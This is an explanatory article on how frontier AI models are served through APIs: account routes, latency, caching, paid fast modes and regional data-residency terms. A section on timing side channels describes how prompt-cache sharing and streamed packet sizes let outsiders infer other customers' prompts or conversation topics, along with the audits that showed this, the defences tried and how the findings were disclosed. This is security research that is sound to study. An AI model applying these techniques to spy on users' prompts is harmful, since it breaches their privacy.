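# API access to frontier AI models: fast service from many regions and the safety controls it needs

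## What is API access to a frontier model, and who handles a request?

An application programming interface (API) lets one program send requests to another and receive the replies. Companies that build frontier models, the most capable AI systems of their time, sell access to them through APIs, as OpenAI does with its GPT models and Anthropic with Claude. The model runs in a data centre, and the customer never receives a copy of it. The customer's program sends text to the data centre over the internet and receives text in reply.

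The provider is the company that develops the model and sets its terms of use. The developer is the person or organisation that holds the API account and builds something on the model, such as a chatbot or a tool for searching contracts. End users are the people who use that product. They have no account with the provider and may not know which model answers them. For instance, Anthropic's *Usage Policy* requires a business to disclose that AI helped produce medical or legal advice, but not to name Claude. A cloud company that runs the model on the provider's behalf can also stand between developer and provider, as can a gateway (or router), which passes its customers' requests on to the models of one or more providers.

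### From the developer's program to the model and back

Suppose a travel company runs a chatbot on its website and a customer asks it to change a flight. The message goes first to the company's server, because that server holds the API key, a secret string that ties a request to an account. OpenAI's *API Overview* warns developers not to put the key in a browser or an app, where strangers could copy it.

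The server then assembles the prompt, which usually contains the company's own instructions, the earlier turns of the conversation and the new message. The much simpler sample request in Anthropic's *Start building with Claude* names a model (Claude Opus 5.5), caps the answer at 1,024 tokens and supplies one message, "Hello, Claude". Tokens are the words and word fragments that a model reads and writes, and developers count them to track costs and limits.

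The developer's system sends a few labels, called headers, with this content. Anthropic's *API overview* lists the key (or a short-lived access token in its place), the API version, the content format and, for some keys, a workspace. A workspace is a subdivision of the developer's organisation, which might be used to separate a test system from the live one. OpenAI's equivalent is the project. None of these headers identifies the end user, so unless the developer adds a code for each customer, requests from ten thousand travellers look to the provider like requests from one account.

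Before the model runs, the provider's systems check the API key and the size of the request, which Anthropic caps at 128 megabytes for ordinary messages. They also check that the account is within its per-minute limits on requests and tokens and its monthly spending limit. Anthropic says these limits are meant to prevent misuse and manage capacity, so a developer who hits one can't conclude that Anthropic suspects misuse.

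The service then runs the trained model to produce an answer, a step called inference. The model generates the answer one token at a time, and the service returns it either piece by piece or whole. The response also includes a unique request ID and identifies the organisation behind the API key. OpenAI also reports the processing time and how much of the account's allowance remains. Developers can attach their own ID to a request. OpenAI logs this ID, so both sides can look for the request even if the connection failed before any answer arrived.

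The key also provides a way to cut off access. A revoked OpenAI key stops working within a few seconds. If the travel company's server had no other key, its chatbot would stop for every customer at once, including those who had done nothing wrong.

### Three routes to one model

On the first-party API, the provider runs the service itself. The developer signs up with the provider, pays it and accepts its rate limits, and the provider receives every prompt and answer. The provider may rent the machines from a cloud company, but oversight depends on who operates the software that runs on them.

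On a partner-operated platform, a company other than the model's provider handles the request. The clearest example is Amazon Bedrock, a service of Amazon Web Services (AWS). According to AWS's *Data protection*, after a provider delivers a model, AWS copies the provider's inference and training software into accounts that the Bedrock team owns and operates. AWS keeps one such account per provider in each region (a geographic cluster of data centres). Providers cannot access these accounts, so they cannot see Bedrock's logs or customers' prompts and answers. AWS also bills the developer and sets the quotas. Anthropic recommends Bedrock to organisations that need AWS to be the only company processing their data.

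A provider still has some control when people reach its models through a cloud company. Anthropic's usage policy applies to people who use Claude this way, and Anthropic requires that humans be able to review traffic to its Claude Fable 5 models. On Bedrock, though, the reviewers work for AWS and, according to AWS's *Data retention*, do not share the content with the model provider, so AWS holds the evidence if someone breaks Anthropic's rules.

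When a cloud company offers Claude, either that company or Anthropic may operate the model. Anthropic also sells a service called Claude Platform on AWS. AWS handles identity checks and billing for it, while Anthropic operates the models and processes the prompts and answers, as Anthropic's *Claude Platform on AWS* explains. Signing up creates an Anthropic organisation and binds the customer to Anthropic's commercial terms. Google Cloud offers one version of Claude that Google manages and another that Anthropic manages. Anthropic operates Claude in Microsoft Foundry. A company that buys Claude through its existing cloud contract therefore has to check the service's terms to learn who can see its data.

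A gateway adds a layer in front of either arrangement. The customer signs up with the gateway, which holds the account with the provider or the cloud company. Developers use gateways because one integration gives them access to models from several providers. The provider, however, knows only the intermediary's account, and many unrelated businesses may be using a single key. Some companies run a gateway only for their own staff, which raises fewer questions. Anthropic permits authorised resellers and forbids unauthorised reselling or proxying.

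| Route | Who holds the account relationship with the developer | Who runs the model | Who handles prompts and answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-party API | The provider | The provider, on its own or rented machines | The provider |
| Partner-operated platform | The cloud company | The cloud company | The cloud company |
| Gateway | The gateway's operator | The provider or cloud company behind the gateway | The gateway's operator, and whoever runs the model |

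### The case for keeping the weights

A provider could also publish the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, instead of offering an API. Anyone with a copy can run the model without the provider, and the provider cannot see how they use it. Publication is very hard to undo because the provider cannot recall the copies.

When OpenAI launched its first API in June 2020, offering models of the GPT-3 family, it gave three reasons for choosing an API over open-sourcing (OpenAI, 2020). The revenue would pay for research. The models were so large and expensive to run that few organisations could have used the weights. An API also made it easier to respond to misuse, because OpenAI could adjust access if a model turned out to have harmful applications. With GPT-2, an earlier model, one of OpenAI's main worries had been disinformation, which is difficult to prevent once a model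 is public.

At first, developers had to request a place in a private beta, and OpenAI had to review each application before it could go live. Reviewers asked, among other things, how open-ended the application was, who its end users would be and how the developer planned to deal with misuse. They looked most closely at products that let anyone generate large amounts of text from arbitrary prompts. In November 2021, OpenAI (2021) dropped the waiting list for developers in supported countries and credited progress on its safeguards, including models that followed instructions better and a free content filter. It published no figures on misuse with the announcement, so outsiders could not verify that explanation. OpenAI continued to review applications before launch, but the emphasis was clearly moving from vetting customers before they got access towards monitoring how they used it.

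Toby Shevlane's *Structured access* (2022) turned this practice into a general proposal. Under structured access, people interact with an AI system at arm's length while the company that built it keeps possession of it. Shevlane requires the company to restrict how people use the system, and to prevent them from getting round the restrictions by modifying or reverse-engineering it. An API largely meets the second condition because users never have access to the weights. But a customer can still train another model on the system's answers, a practice known as distillation, and the new model has none of the original provider's controls. Anthropic's policy forbids this without its permission.

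*Sharing Powerful AI Models*, Shevlane's short summary of the paper, cites the Collingridge dilemma, the theory that a technology's effects are already irreversible by the time they become apparent. A company that serves its model through an API can still act after release, when it knows more. It can watch how people use the model, cut off those who break the rules, and narrow or withdraw the model if the damage proves serious.

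Shevlane himself raises several objections to structured access. One is that it concentrates power. OpenAI alone decided which uses of GPT-3 to permit (it ruled out targeted political advertising, for example), and Shevlane suggests that a neutral third party or eventually a government might take over such decisions. The policy OpenAI defended as safer was also the one that brought in revenue. That is a reason to ask for evidence of how often providers use the control they retain, though it does not make the safety argument wrong.

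Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured access for third-party research on frontier AI models*, accept that gated releases limit the spread of dangerous capabilities, but point out that they also make it harder for outsiders to study and evaluate the models. Shevlane proposes keeping the gate but giving researchers deeper access. They could have special logins, study versions of the model saved at earlier stages of training, or submit code that the company runs on the model for them. He notes that researchers had already tested GPT-3's truthfulness and biases through the API alone. It remains uncertain how far any of this applies to other forms of access. Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024), in *Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance*, argue that nobody yet understands the consequences of different styles of access well, which leaves decision-makers short of evidence. An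 API does allow a provider to respond to problems, but whether it responds in time depends on what it notices.

### What developers give up

The provider's control over the model creates risks for the developer. OpenAI cautions that a model's behaviour can change from one version to the next and advises developers to pin a version and run their own tests. Anthropic reserves the right to slow down, limit, suspend or end access even if it only suspects a violation. An older edition of OpenAI's *Business Terms* made the account holder responsible for everything its end users did and did not promise uninterrupted service. A developer who holds a model's weights avoids these risks but needs the hardware and expertise to run it.

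Developers usually prepare for outages by having a second supplier ready. Anthropic notes that Claude Platform on AWS draws on separate capacity from both its first-party API and Bedrock, so a developer can use more than one of them and switch when one fails. One developer's traffic may therefore go to two or three companies.

The other loss is privacy, because everything in the prompt leaves the developer's control, including whatever the travel company's customer typed about a medical reason for missing a flight. OpenAI does not train its models on API data unless the developer opts in, but by default it keeps abuse-monitoring logs, which may contain prompts and answers, usually for up to 30 days but sometimes longer. Under a zero data retention (ZDR) arrangement, the provider does not keep the content of requests and answers, with stated exceptions.

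Providers keep such logs because they enforce their rules after answering a request as well as during it. Inline checks run before or during the answer and can stop it. Many use classifiers, which are smaller models or components that score text or the model's internal state for signs of prohibited use. Anthropic says that a block by its real-time safeguards does not by itself indicate a violation, which implies that they also stop legitimate work. In retrospective monitoring, providers review traffic after delivering the answers and can find patterns that no single exchange reveals, such as an account asking a hundred innocuous questions that together amount to planning an attack. Inline checks can prevent harm but leave little time to reach a judgement, while retrospective monitoring allows more time and context, provided that the records have been kept.

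### A scattered service and a joined-up view

Providers and cloud companies offer the service from many regions because developers want fast answers and some must keep their data in a particular part of the world. Inference for a request can run in one location while the data is stored afterwards in another. A developer who picks Japan in OpenAI's settings gets storage in Japan, but the model may run elsewhere. On Bedrock, each region has its own deployment accounts, and a customer's data retention setting in one region does not carry over to other regions.

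Enforcement, by contrast, depends on bringing records together, because a pattern of abuse may be spread over weeks, accounts and companies. Anthropic sees the traffic on the services it operates and AWS sees what passes through Bedrock, while a gateway's operator may be the only one who knows which customer sent which request. If someone misuses Claude through all three, each company has only part of the evidence unless the others share what they know.

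## What makes an API request fast or slow?

A developer who asks for a nearby region usually wants faster answers, but distance is only one part of the wait and often a small one. The total time T for a single request is roughly

T = network + queue + prefill + (output tokens × time per token)

During an API request, data travels between the developer's server and the data centre (network), and the request waits for room on the machines that run the model (queue). The model then reads the prompt (prefill) and writes the answer (decoding). It can process the prompt's tokens in parallel, so reading a thousand tokens takes far less time than writing a thousand. In decoding, each token depends on the ones before it, so the time grows with the length of the answer. Safety checks can add some delay.

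Time to first token is the delay between sending a request and receiving the first piece of the answer. It includes time spent on the network, in the queue, on prefill and on generating the first token. Chatbot users notice this delay most, because a streaming service sends each piece of the answer as soon as the model has written it. For a program that needs the complete answer before it can act, the total time, T, matters more.

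Many current models also write out their reasoning before they answer, and the end user may see none of it. Those tokens take as long to generate as any others, so at 80 tokens a second, 2,000 tokens of reasoning delay the start of the answer by 25 seconds. Choosing a different region won't remove this delay.

### When a nearby region matters

Suppose a round trip takes 20 milliseconds to a near region and 200 milliseconds to a far one, there is no queue, prefill takes 0.2 seconds, and the model generates 80 tokens a second. A request on a new connection needs three round trips: one to open the connection, one to agree on encryption, and one to send the prompt and get the first token back.

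| Illustrative request | Near region | Far region | Cost of distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| One 5-token answer, new connection | 0.32 s | 0.86 s | 0.54 s |
| One 800-token answer, new connection | 10.3 s | 10.8 s | 0.54 s |
| Fifty 5-token answers in sequence, open connection | 14.1 s | 23.1 s | 9 s |

A five-token answer, such as a label that sorts a customer's message into "refund request" or "change of flight", takes more than two and a half times as long from the far region because of the extra half-second. The same delay adds about 5% to the 800-token answer, which few people would notice.

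The third row is typical of agents, programs that call a model repeatedly and use the result of each step in the next. The calls can't overlap, so the agent waits for the network fifty times. Keeping the connection open limits each wait to one round trip, for a total of 9 seconds. If the agent opened a new connection for every call, the total would be 27 seconds.

The relevant distance is between the model and the developer's server. If the travel company has customers in Sydney but runs its server next to the model, an agent can make its fifty calls locally, and only the customer's message and the final reply cross the ocean. Moving the server may therefore shorten the wait as much as moving the model. A nearby region is worth paying for when someone is waiting for a short answer, such as in a voice call, or when a task involves many small steps in sequence. It helps very little with long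 reports or overnight jobs.

One person's measurements on Amazon Bedrock broadly fit this pattern. *Amazon Bedrock Cross-Region Inference Profile 实测*, an April 2026 blog post by chaosreload, timed a short question sent from six regions. From Tokyo, the first data from Claude Sonnet 4.6 arrived after a median of 663 milliseconds if the request had to stay in Japan and 988 milliseconds if AWS could process it anywhere in the world. From Virginia, the equivalent restriction made almost no difference. chaosreload suspects that AWS sent the unrestricted requests from Tokyo to the United States, but the responses did not show where the model ran.

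Distance probably explains only part of the gap. It should delay the first and last tokens by about the same amount, but the first data from Tokyo arrived 325 milliseconds later and the complete answers almost 500 milliseconds later. Busier machines or longer answers could explain the rest. The post also gives the total number of calls as 1,260, but the test plan it describes (21 combinations, 30 runs each) adds up to 630. It is a useful illustration, but I would not plan a service around its exact figures.

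### How the machines serve many requests at once

Providers also work on the other terms of the formula. The most basic technique is batching, in which one machine writes answers for many customers at once. To produce a token, the chips must read the model's weights from memory, which often takes longer than the arithmetic. Thirty requests in a batch can share one read, so the provider gets many more tokens from the same hardware. In modern systems, a new request can join a batch between tokens without waiting for the other answers to finish. Larger batches shorten the queue and lower the cost, but beyond some point they slow down each answer.

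As the model processes each token, it calculates intermediate results called key-value states, which, as OpenAI explains, let it refer back to earlier tokens. The server stores these states in a key-value cache so that the model doesn't have to process the entire conversation again for every new token. The cache grows with the conversation and takes up scarce memory on the chips, so long prompts leave room for fewer customers' requests in a batch.

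Reading the prompt (prefill) is heavy on arithmetic, while writing the answer (decoding) is heavy on memory. When one machine does both, one customer's 300-page contract can delay answers that other customers are already receiving. Some operators therefore have one machine read the prompt and pass the key-value cache to another, which writes the answer. The cache can be large, so this only helps if the connection between the machines is very fast.

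Speculative decoding speeds up the generation of the answer. A small, fast model drafts the next few tokens, and the large model checks them together in one pass that takes little longer than generating a single token. The large model keeps the draft up to the first token it rejects, replaces that token and continues from there. With the right acceptance rule, this does not reduce the quality of the answer. The gain depends on how often the small model predicts the large model's output correctly, so predictable text such as routine code is generated faster than unusual prose.

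Prompt caching saves work by keeping the key-value states after an answer is finished and reusing them when another prompt begins with the same text. For example, a travel company might start every prompt with the same 3,000 tokens of instructions, which the model then doesn't have to process again for each customer. The match has to be exact from the first token. If a developer puts the current time at the top of the instructions, the service can't reuse the text after it once the time changes. Moving the time to the end lets the service reuse the instructions that come before it.

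According to OpenAI's *Prompt Caching 201*, caching starts at 1,024 tokens and can last up to 24 hours with an extended setting, but the second request must reach the same machine as the first to use the cache. This requirement conflicts with spreading traffic over many regions. In *Multi-region endpoints are available for Claude on Vertex AI*, Lyall and Li (2026) explain that Google first tries to send a Claude request to the region that already holds the cached prompt, and uses another region in the same geography if that one is busy. The nearest region is therefore not always the fastest for a long prompt.

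Prompt caching can save only a modest amount of time. *CacheProbe* (Fahey, 2026) tested small models at three companies in late 2025, using prompts of 4,096 tokens. At Fireworks, which hosts openly published models, a cache hit cut the mean time to first token from 0.445 to 0.403 seconds. The drop was similar for OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, but small enough that it could have been chance. Caching can save more time with larger models and much longer prompts. For many developers, the discount on cached input matters more. OpenAI's July 2026 price list, *Fast mode for API Customers*, lists cached input for GPT-5.6 Sol at a tenth of the normal input price.

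### Paying for faster output

Developers can also pay for speed. Anthropic's *Fast mode* offers up to 2.5 times as many output tokens per second from the same model, at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens for Claude Opus 5.5. Anthropic says it mainly increases output speed rather than reducing time to first token, so it helps with the 800-token answer in the example but hardly at all with the 5-token label. Anthropic describes Fast mode only as a faster configuration and doesn't explain what changes. Smaller batches would produce this effect and justify the price, but that is a guess.

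Switching to fast mode partway through a long conversation costs more than choosing it at the start. Anthropic's *Fast mode* guide for Claude Code, its programming tool, warns that the fast and standard modes keep separate prompt caches. A developer who switches midway therefore pays the full fast-mode price for the model to read the whole conversation again.

OpenAI's equivalent, called Priority processing until 30 July 2026, also promises up to 2.5 times the standard speed for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Fast mode* lists the price as twice the standard rate, or $8 and $40 per million input and output tokens for shorter prompts, under a promotion guaranteed only until 21 November 2026. OpenAI also commits to giving enterprise customers more than 80 tokens a second 99% of the time. It measures this by the median request in each five-minute period, so nearly half of the requests in a period could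 be slower without breaking the commitment. GPT-6 Astra has no such guarantee, and OpenAI's *Fast mode FAQ* says that Fast mode for Astra does not support EU data residency, so some customers must choose between speed and region.

The largest increase in speed comes from different hardware. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) announced up to 750 tokens a second for GPT-5.6 Sol, up to 14 times the standard speed, on machines from the chip company Cerebras. Both figures are OpenAI's own. If both maximums refer to the same conditions, standard processing ran at about 54 tokens a second. Only selected customers could use the preview in August. OpenAI now also lists Ultrafast for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol.

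Measurements from actual traffic are harder to find. *GPT-6 Astra (Fast)*, a page from the gateway operator Vercel, lists a median of 1.1 seconds to first token and 84 tokens a second. These figures depend on the prompts Vercel's customers sent, so they are a poor guide to the speed of any particular application. Still, 1.1 seconds is nearly twice as long as all three round trips to the far region took in the example, so much of the wait for a large model must come from something other than distance.

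Location matters more when output is faster. At 750 tokens a second, the 800-token answer from the example takes about 1.3 seconds from the near region and 1.9 from the far one. Distance adds about 40% to the wait, compared with 5% at ordinary speed. A developer who pays for Ultrafast but sends requests halfway round the world loses a good part of the extra speed they paid for.

### What timing reveals about other people's prompts

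Several of these techniques make the speed of an answer depend on its content or on what other customers have recently sent. This creates a side channel, which means that anyone who can measure the speed may learn something about the text without breaking into an account or decrypting a message.

Prompt caching can leak information between customers who share a cache. A customer who gets an unusually fast response can infer that someone else recently submitted a prompt with the same beginning. Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, tested how widely commercial services shared their caches, using their own accounts as both "victim" and "attacker". In one set of trials, the victim sent a long prompt of random letters, and the attacker then sent a prompt that began the same way. In the other set, the attacker sent a new random prompt that could not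 be in the cache. If the service did not share cached prompts between the two accounts, the attacker's response times should be similar in both sets.

The researchers collected 250 timings of each kind and counted a difference only if the probability of it arising by chance was less than one in 100 million. They tested a single user first, then two users in one organisation, and finally unrelated users. In September and October 2024, they found caching at 8 of 17 providers, and 7 of the 8 shared a cache among all their customers. OpenAI was one of the seven because of an embedding model, which turns text into numbers for search. Its chat model, like Anthropic's, shared cached prompts only within an organisation, as both companies stated in their documentation.

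The audit could miss a cache that existed. DeepSeek's responses reported cache hits, but the audit did not detect them from the timings. The way OpenAI's embedding model reused cached text also implied that it was a decoder-only transformer, a design detail that OpenAI had not published.

Gu and colleagues tried to recover unknown prompts piece by piece but could not do it in practice, because a single wrong guess ruins the match and every attempt puts the attacker's own text in the cache, which spoils later measurements. Confirming a guess is much easier than discovering a text from nothing, so the greater danger is to prompts that follow a known template with a few private details filled in. The researchers did not demonstrate such an attack.

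The researchers told the affected providers in October 2024 and waited more than 60 days before publishing. At least five providers made changes, such as no longer sharing caches between organisations, and OpenAI fixed its embedding service. OpenAI's *Prompt Caching 101* now states that only members of the same organisation can share a cache.

That fix works only if the people using an organisation's account trust one another, and a gateway can put unrelated customers on the same account. Fahey repeated the tests in November and December 2025 with OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks. When he sent requests to them directly, none of them shared caches between separate accounts. When he sent requests through the gateway OpenRouter with its default settings, unrelated customers shared caches at all three, because OpenRouter used its own account for everybody. A second customer's test prompts hit the first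 customer's cache every time at Groq and 4.8% of the time at OpenAI. The sharing disappeared when customers supplied their own provider keys to OpenRouter.

Fahey goes too far in treating the recovery of whole prompts as an established attack, because Gu and colleagues had failed to make it work. The loss of isolation is a real problem even without that attack. Fahey reported the problem to OpenRouter, which acknowledged the report and asked to see his code, but he heard nothing more after granting access.

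Streaming opens a second side channel, which an eavesdropper can exploit without an account. Encryption hides the words of an answer but leaves the size and timing of each piece visible to an internet provider, a government or someone on the same Wi-Fi network. If the service sends one token at a time, the sizes follow the lengths of the words. *Whisper Leak* (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025), a Microsoft study, examined whether patterns in size and timing reveal the subject of a conversation.

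McDonald and Bar Or asked 28 models whether money laundering is legal, phrasing the question 100 ways and sending each version to each model up to 100 times. They mixed the results with answers to 11,716 unrelated questions, then trained classifiers to pick out the money-laundering conversations from packet sizes and timings alone. The classifiers did well on most models. For 17 of the 28, they projected that an eavesdropper could identify a fifth of the target conversations with no false alarms, even if only about one conversation in 10,000 was about money laundering.

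The "without a false alarm" claim needs caution, as McDonald and Bar Or advise. To catch one target conversation under those conditions, an eavesdropper would have to check about 50,000 unrelated ones, and a single false alarm among them would make half of the accusations wrong. A test with fewer than 12,000 unrelated conversations cannot rule out a false-alarm rate of one in 50,000. The result does show that encrypted traffic reveals the subject of a conversation far too often, which is a serious problem for people whose governments punish them for asking about that subject.

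Speculative decoding adds to the problem because easy passages arrive faster than difficult ones. McDonald and Bar Or cite earlier work by Nicholas Carlini and Milad Nasr, who used these timing differences to infer properties of prompts and answers.

Every defence has a drawback. Adding random padding to each piece uses more bandwidth, sending several tokens together makes the text appear in bursts, and mixing in dummy packets doubles or triples the traffic. Sending at least five tokens at a time removed most of the risk for most of the models that McDonald and Bar Or tested, but GPT-4o mini remained vulnerable. Random padding on Microsoft's version of that model lowered the classifier's score from 97.5% to 92.9%, where 100% is perfect. McDonald and Bar Or judged that this probably made the attack impractical for the time being, but such a small drop is fairly weak support for that conclusion.

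Microsoft's researchers began notifying providers in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI introduced fixes in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October, all after the researchers had collected their main results. Other providers declined to act or never replied.

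## How is one model served from many regions?

A company that serves a model on several continents installs a copy in each region where it has suitable chips. Any copy can answer a given request, so the company has to decide how freely the service may choose among them. More freedom makes it easier to find a machine that isn't busy, but harder to tell a customer where their data went.

Developers choose where their requests can be processed through the endpoint, which is the address their program sends requests to, or through a setting in the request. A global endpoint lets the service run the model in any region that has it. A geographic endpoint limits the service to a named area, such as the EU or the United States, which usually contains several regions. Google calls these endpoints "multi-region", and Microsoft calls the areas "data zones". A single-region endpoint limits the service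 to one region. It can keep working if one data centre fails, but the service can't send its requests elsewhere if the whole region fails or runs out of capacity.

### How the service picks a region

The routing software has to rule out regions that lie outside the permitted area or don't have the requested model, then find one with spare capacity. *The global endpoint offers improved availability for Anthropic’s Claude on Vertex AI* (Yao and Pareek, 2025) describes how Google does this worldwide. As on its geographic endpoints, Google prefers the region that already holds the cached prompt. Otherwise, it sends the request to any region with available capacity. AWS says only that its routing takes account of traffic, demand and resource use, so a developer can't predict where a particular request will run.

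Time zones probably explain part of the benefit. When the travel company's European customers are busy at 11 a.m., it is 5 a.m. in Virginia, and some machines there may be idle. A global endpoint can send the company's requests to those machines, but a European endpoint has to serve them alongside requests from other European businesses.

Access to spare capacity does not always protect a developer from an outage. Lyall and Li say Google's multi-region endpoints protect against an outage in a single region. Microsoft is more cautious about Foundry, saying that on its pay-as-you-go global and data zone deployments, an interruption in the primary region affects all the traffic it initially routes there. A "global" deployment may therefore not keep working through every regional failure, and a developer may need a second deployment elsewhere to switch to.

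### A request through Amazon Bedrock, step by step

AWS's *Geographic cross-Region inference* uses the example of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and three American regions. Suppose the travel company's server calls the model from Virginia.

1. The server sends its request to Virginia, the source region. It names an inference profile, which lists the regions that may run the model. The US profile has three destination regions: Virginia, Ohio and Oregon.
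2. AWS checks that the company has permission to use the profile, and to use the model in all three destinations.
3. The routing software picks a destination, which may be Virginia itself.
4. If it picks Oregon, AWS sends the encrypted prompt there over its own network. A machine in Oregon writes the answer, and the company's server receives it through Virginia.
5. Any data that AWS stores stays in Virginia.

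Many companies block the regions they don't use as a security measure, but AWS warns that blocking any one destination stops cross-region inference from working properly. If the travel company has blocked Oregon, for example, AWS doesn't simply split the requests between Virginia and Ohio.

A global profile works in much the same way, except that it can send a request to any supported commercial region in the world. AWS's *Global cross-Region inference* explains that AWS records the requested region as "unspecified" when it checks permission for the global model. A rule that allows only certain regions therefore blocks the request, but a company that instead forbids certain regions by name also has to forbid "unspecified" to prevent global routing.

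A nearby source region doesn't guarantee nearby processing. In June 2026, AWS's *Regional availability* listed no single-region option for Nova 2 Lite, one of Amazon's own models. Developers could call it from London, Seoul or Mumbai only through a global profile.

### What the main services offer

Anthropic's *Data residency* describes separate settings for where inference runs and where data is stored. Developers can set the `inference_geo` parameter to "us" for each request or leave it at "global", the default, and an administrator can restrict a whole workspace. Each response includes a field showing where inference ran. The storage setting has only one value, the United States, and it also determines where Anthropic converts images and runs code for the model. A European developer can't choose European processing or storage through Anthropic's own API.

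OpenAI offers ten storage regions: the United States, Europe, Australia, Canada, Japan, India, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United Arab Emirates. It runs inference locally only in the US, Europe and the UAE, and the UAE has only three of the main text models. Developers can choose a region for a whole project or, for the US and Europe, send individual requests to a regional address.

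| Service | Date of terms | Processing location | Storage location | Extra cost over global processing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's first-party API | November 2026 | US or global | US | 10% for US-only |
| OpenAI's first-party API | November 2026 | US, Europe, UAE (few models) or global | Ten regions | 10% on models released since 5 March 2026 |
| Amazon Bedrock | June–November 2026 | One region (some models), a geography such as the US or EU, or global | Source region | About 10% for a geography |
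| Claude on Google Cloud (Google managed) | April 2026 | One region, US, EU or global | Within the chosen region or geography; no guarantee on the global endpoint | Varies; global is generally cheaper |
| OpenAI models on Microsoft Foundry | June–September 2026 | One region or country, a US, EU or Asia-Pacific zone, or global | Chosen Azure geography | About 10% for GPT-5.1 in a data zone |

The same label can cover different places. OpenAI's "Europe" is the European Economic Area plus Switzerland. Microsoft's EU data zone included Norway and Switzerland in May 2026, although neither belongs to the EU. Microsoft also reserves the right to add regions without notice. A developer whose contract says "EU member states only" can't rely on the zone's name.

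In July 2026, Microsoft announced an Asia-Pacific data zone. In *If You Pick Azure's Data Zone, How Much Actually Stays in Japan?*, Hamamoto (2026) describes an IT manager in Japan who had written in an approval document that a data zone deployment kept his company's data inside the country. The data was stored in Japan, but Microsoft's documentation allowed processing in "any Asia Pacific nation" and did not list the nations. The manager kept the deployment and corrected the document.

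A "regional" deployment may not stay in one region. In June, Microsoft's documentation placed processing in the deployment region. By September, according to Hamamoto, it allowed Microsoft to move processing between regions in the same geography, which in Japan means between the Tokyo area and Osaka. Such a move would satisfy a requirement to keep processing in Japan, but not a customer's promise to use one particular region.

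An address in a region does not guarantee that inference runs there, as Claude on Microsoft Foundry shows. InfoQ's *Claude Reaches GA on Microsoft Foundry* (2026) reported in July that European customers could use an address in Sweden, but that the deployment was global, so inference could run anywhere. Only the US had a data zone for Claude. In late November, the regional table in Anthropic's *Deploy Claude confidently, wherever you are* still marked Foundry in Europe as "coming soon", but the FAQ below it implied that European customers could already choose a country on Foundry. The table is probably the safer guide.

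### The price of staying in one area

Anthropic's surcharge applies to every type of token, including those read from a prompt cache. Anthropic's *Pricing* lists Claude Opus 5.5 at $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, which become $4.40 and $22 with US-only inference. If the travel company uses 500 million input tokens and 100 million output tokens a month, its bill rises from $4,000 to $4,400. The surcharge also applies to fast mode prices, raising them to $8.80 and $44.

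OpenAI applies its 10% surcharge to "data residency endpoints" and mentions no exception for regions that only store data. A developer who chooses Japan therefore seems to pay extra without getting local inference.

The cloud companies' prices are similar. Microsoft listed GPT-5.1 at $1.25 and $10 globally, and at $1.38 and $11 in its US and EU data zones. In October 2025, Anthropic reported that regional endpoints cost 10% more on both Bedrock and Google Cloud, starting with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

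AWS's *Regional availability by models* explains that AWS doesn't charge for routing a request across regions, but for some models it sets a lower price per token when the request may go anywhere.

Anthropic suggests that regional prices may reflect the cost of dedicated infrastructure. That is plausible, because a company that can't send requests elsewhere at busy times needs more spare machines in each region. But costs surely differ between Virginia and Tokyo, so the same round figure at so many companies looks more like a pricing convention than a reflection of actual costs.

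### What a residency promise leaves out

OpenAI's promise covers customer content, such as prompts and answers, but not what OpenAI calls system data, which may go anywhere. System data includes account details, usage statistics, billing information and support requests. It also includes the schema for structured outputs, a template in which the developer specifies the fields an answer must contain. If a clinic puts a patient's name or a confidential project title in the template, the promise does not cover that text.

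Content can also leave the region when a user is outside it. If a customer of the travel company opens the chatbot on holiday in Brazil, the answer has to be sent there, and OpenAI's commitment to keep data in the region does not cover that transfer. The commitment also does not cover other companies' products. When a model looks up a booking through an outside tool, it sends data to the company that runs the tool, under that company's terms. Anthropic similarly warns that even with US-only inference in Claude Enterprise, its product for large organisations, connected services such as Slack and Google Drive may process data outside the US.

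An encrypted request has to be decrypted before the model can read it. For its US and European addresses, OpenAI uses a service from the network company Cloudflare to ensure that this happens inside the region. It describes no such arrangement for the other eight. In regions without local inference, OpenAI may also temporarily store content outside the region while it handles the request, and keeping a prompt cache for longer may require this too.

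Microsoft's residency promise covers abuse-monitoring logs, according to Hamamoto, but such promises don't settle which government can demand the data. Under the US CLOUD Act, American authorities can require a US company to hand over data it holds abroad. InfoQ raises this as a concern about Anthropic, but Microsoft, OpenAI, AWS and Google are also American companies, so switching between them doesn't remove the concern.

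### Why customers accept the restrictions

Data-protection law is the most common reason for keeping data in a particular region. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) doesn't generally require personal data to stay in Europe, but it sets conditions for sending the data elsewhere. Many organisations would rather avoid the transfer than prove they have met the conditions. Banks and hospitals often face further rules from their own regulators. Other companies have promised their customers by contract that data will stay in a certain place.

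InfoQ collected reactions to the Foundry launch from LinkedIn and Reddit. An IT architect in outpatient cancer care said his organisation used OpenAI's models on Azure because it needed guaranteed inference in the EU. Someone who worked with a large Dutch bank wrote that the bank did not allow Claude through Foundry because it lacked that guarantee. These comments show that some customers will choose a different model to get inference in the region they need, but they are too few to show how common such requirements are, and the one about the bank is anonymous.

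Customers who require a specific location have less capacity available. Microsoft gives global deployments the highest default quotas. Google sets separate quotas for global, multi-region and regional endpoints, so a developer who has used up the regional quota could switch to the global one if the rules permitted it. Anthropic's own API applies one set of rate limits to both location settings, so choosing "us" doesn't change the allowance.

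They also have fewer models to choose from. Hamamoto counted what Microsoft offered from its Japan East region on 6 September 2026. The global list had 37 entries in the main table of OpenAI models, and the Asia-Pacific zone had five. Pay-as-you-go processing inside Japan also had five, but only GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 mini could write answers. The other three turned text into numbers for search. Customers who reserved capacity in advance had 15 entries to choose from, including GPT-5.4 but not GPT-5.5 or GPT-5.6. They pay for that capacity even when it stands idle, so large companies can afford this wider choice more easily than small ones.

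New features tend to arrive later or not at all when processing is restricted to particular regions. Microsoft gives global deployments new models and features first. It offers half-price batch processing, for jobs that can wait up to a day, in global and data zone deployments but not in single-region ones. When Google introduced multi-region endpoints for Claude in April 2026, they supported only Claude Opus 4.7, while the global endpoint already supported ten models. OpenAI's Ultrafast mode for GPT-6 Astra is available with global or US processing, but not with European processing.

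### London and nowhere else

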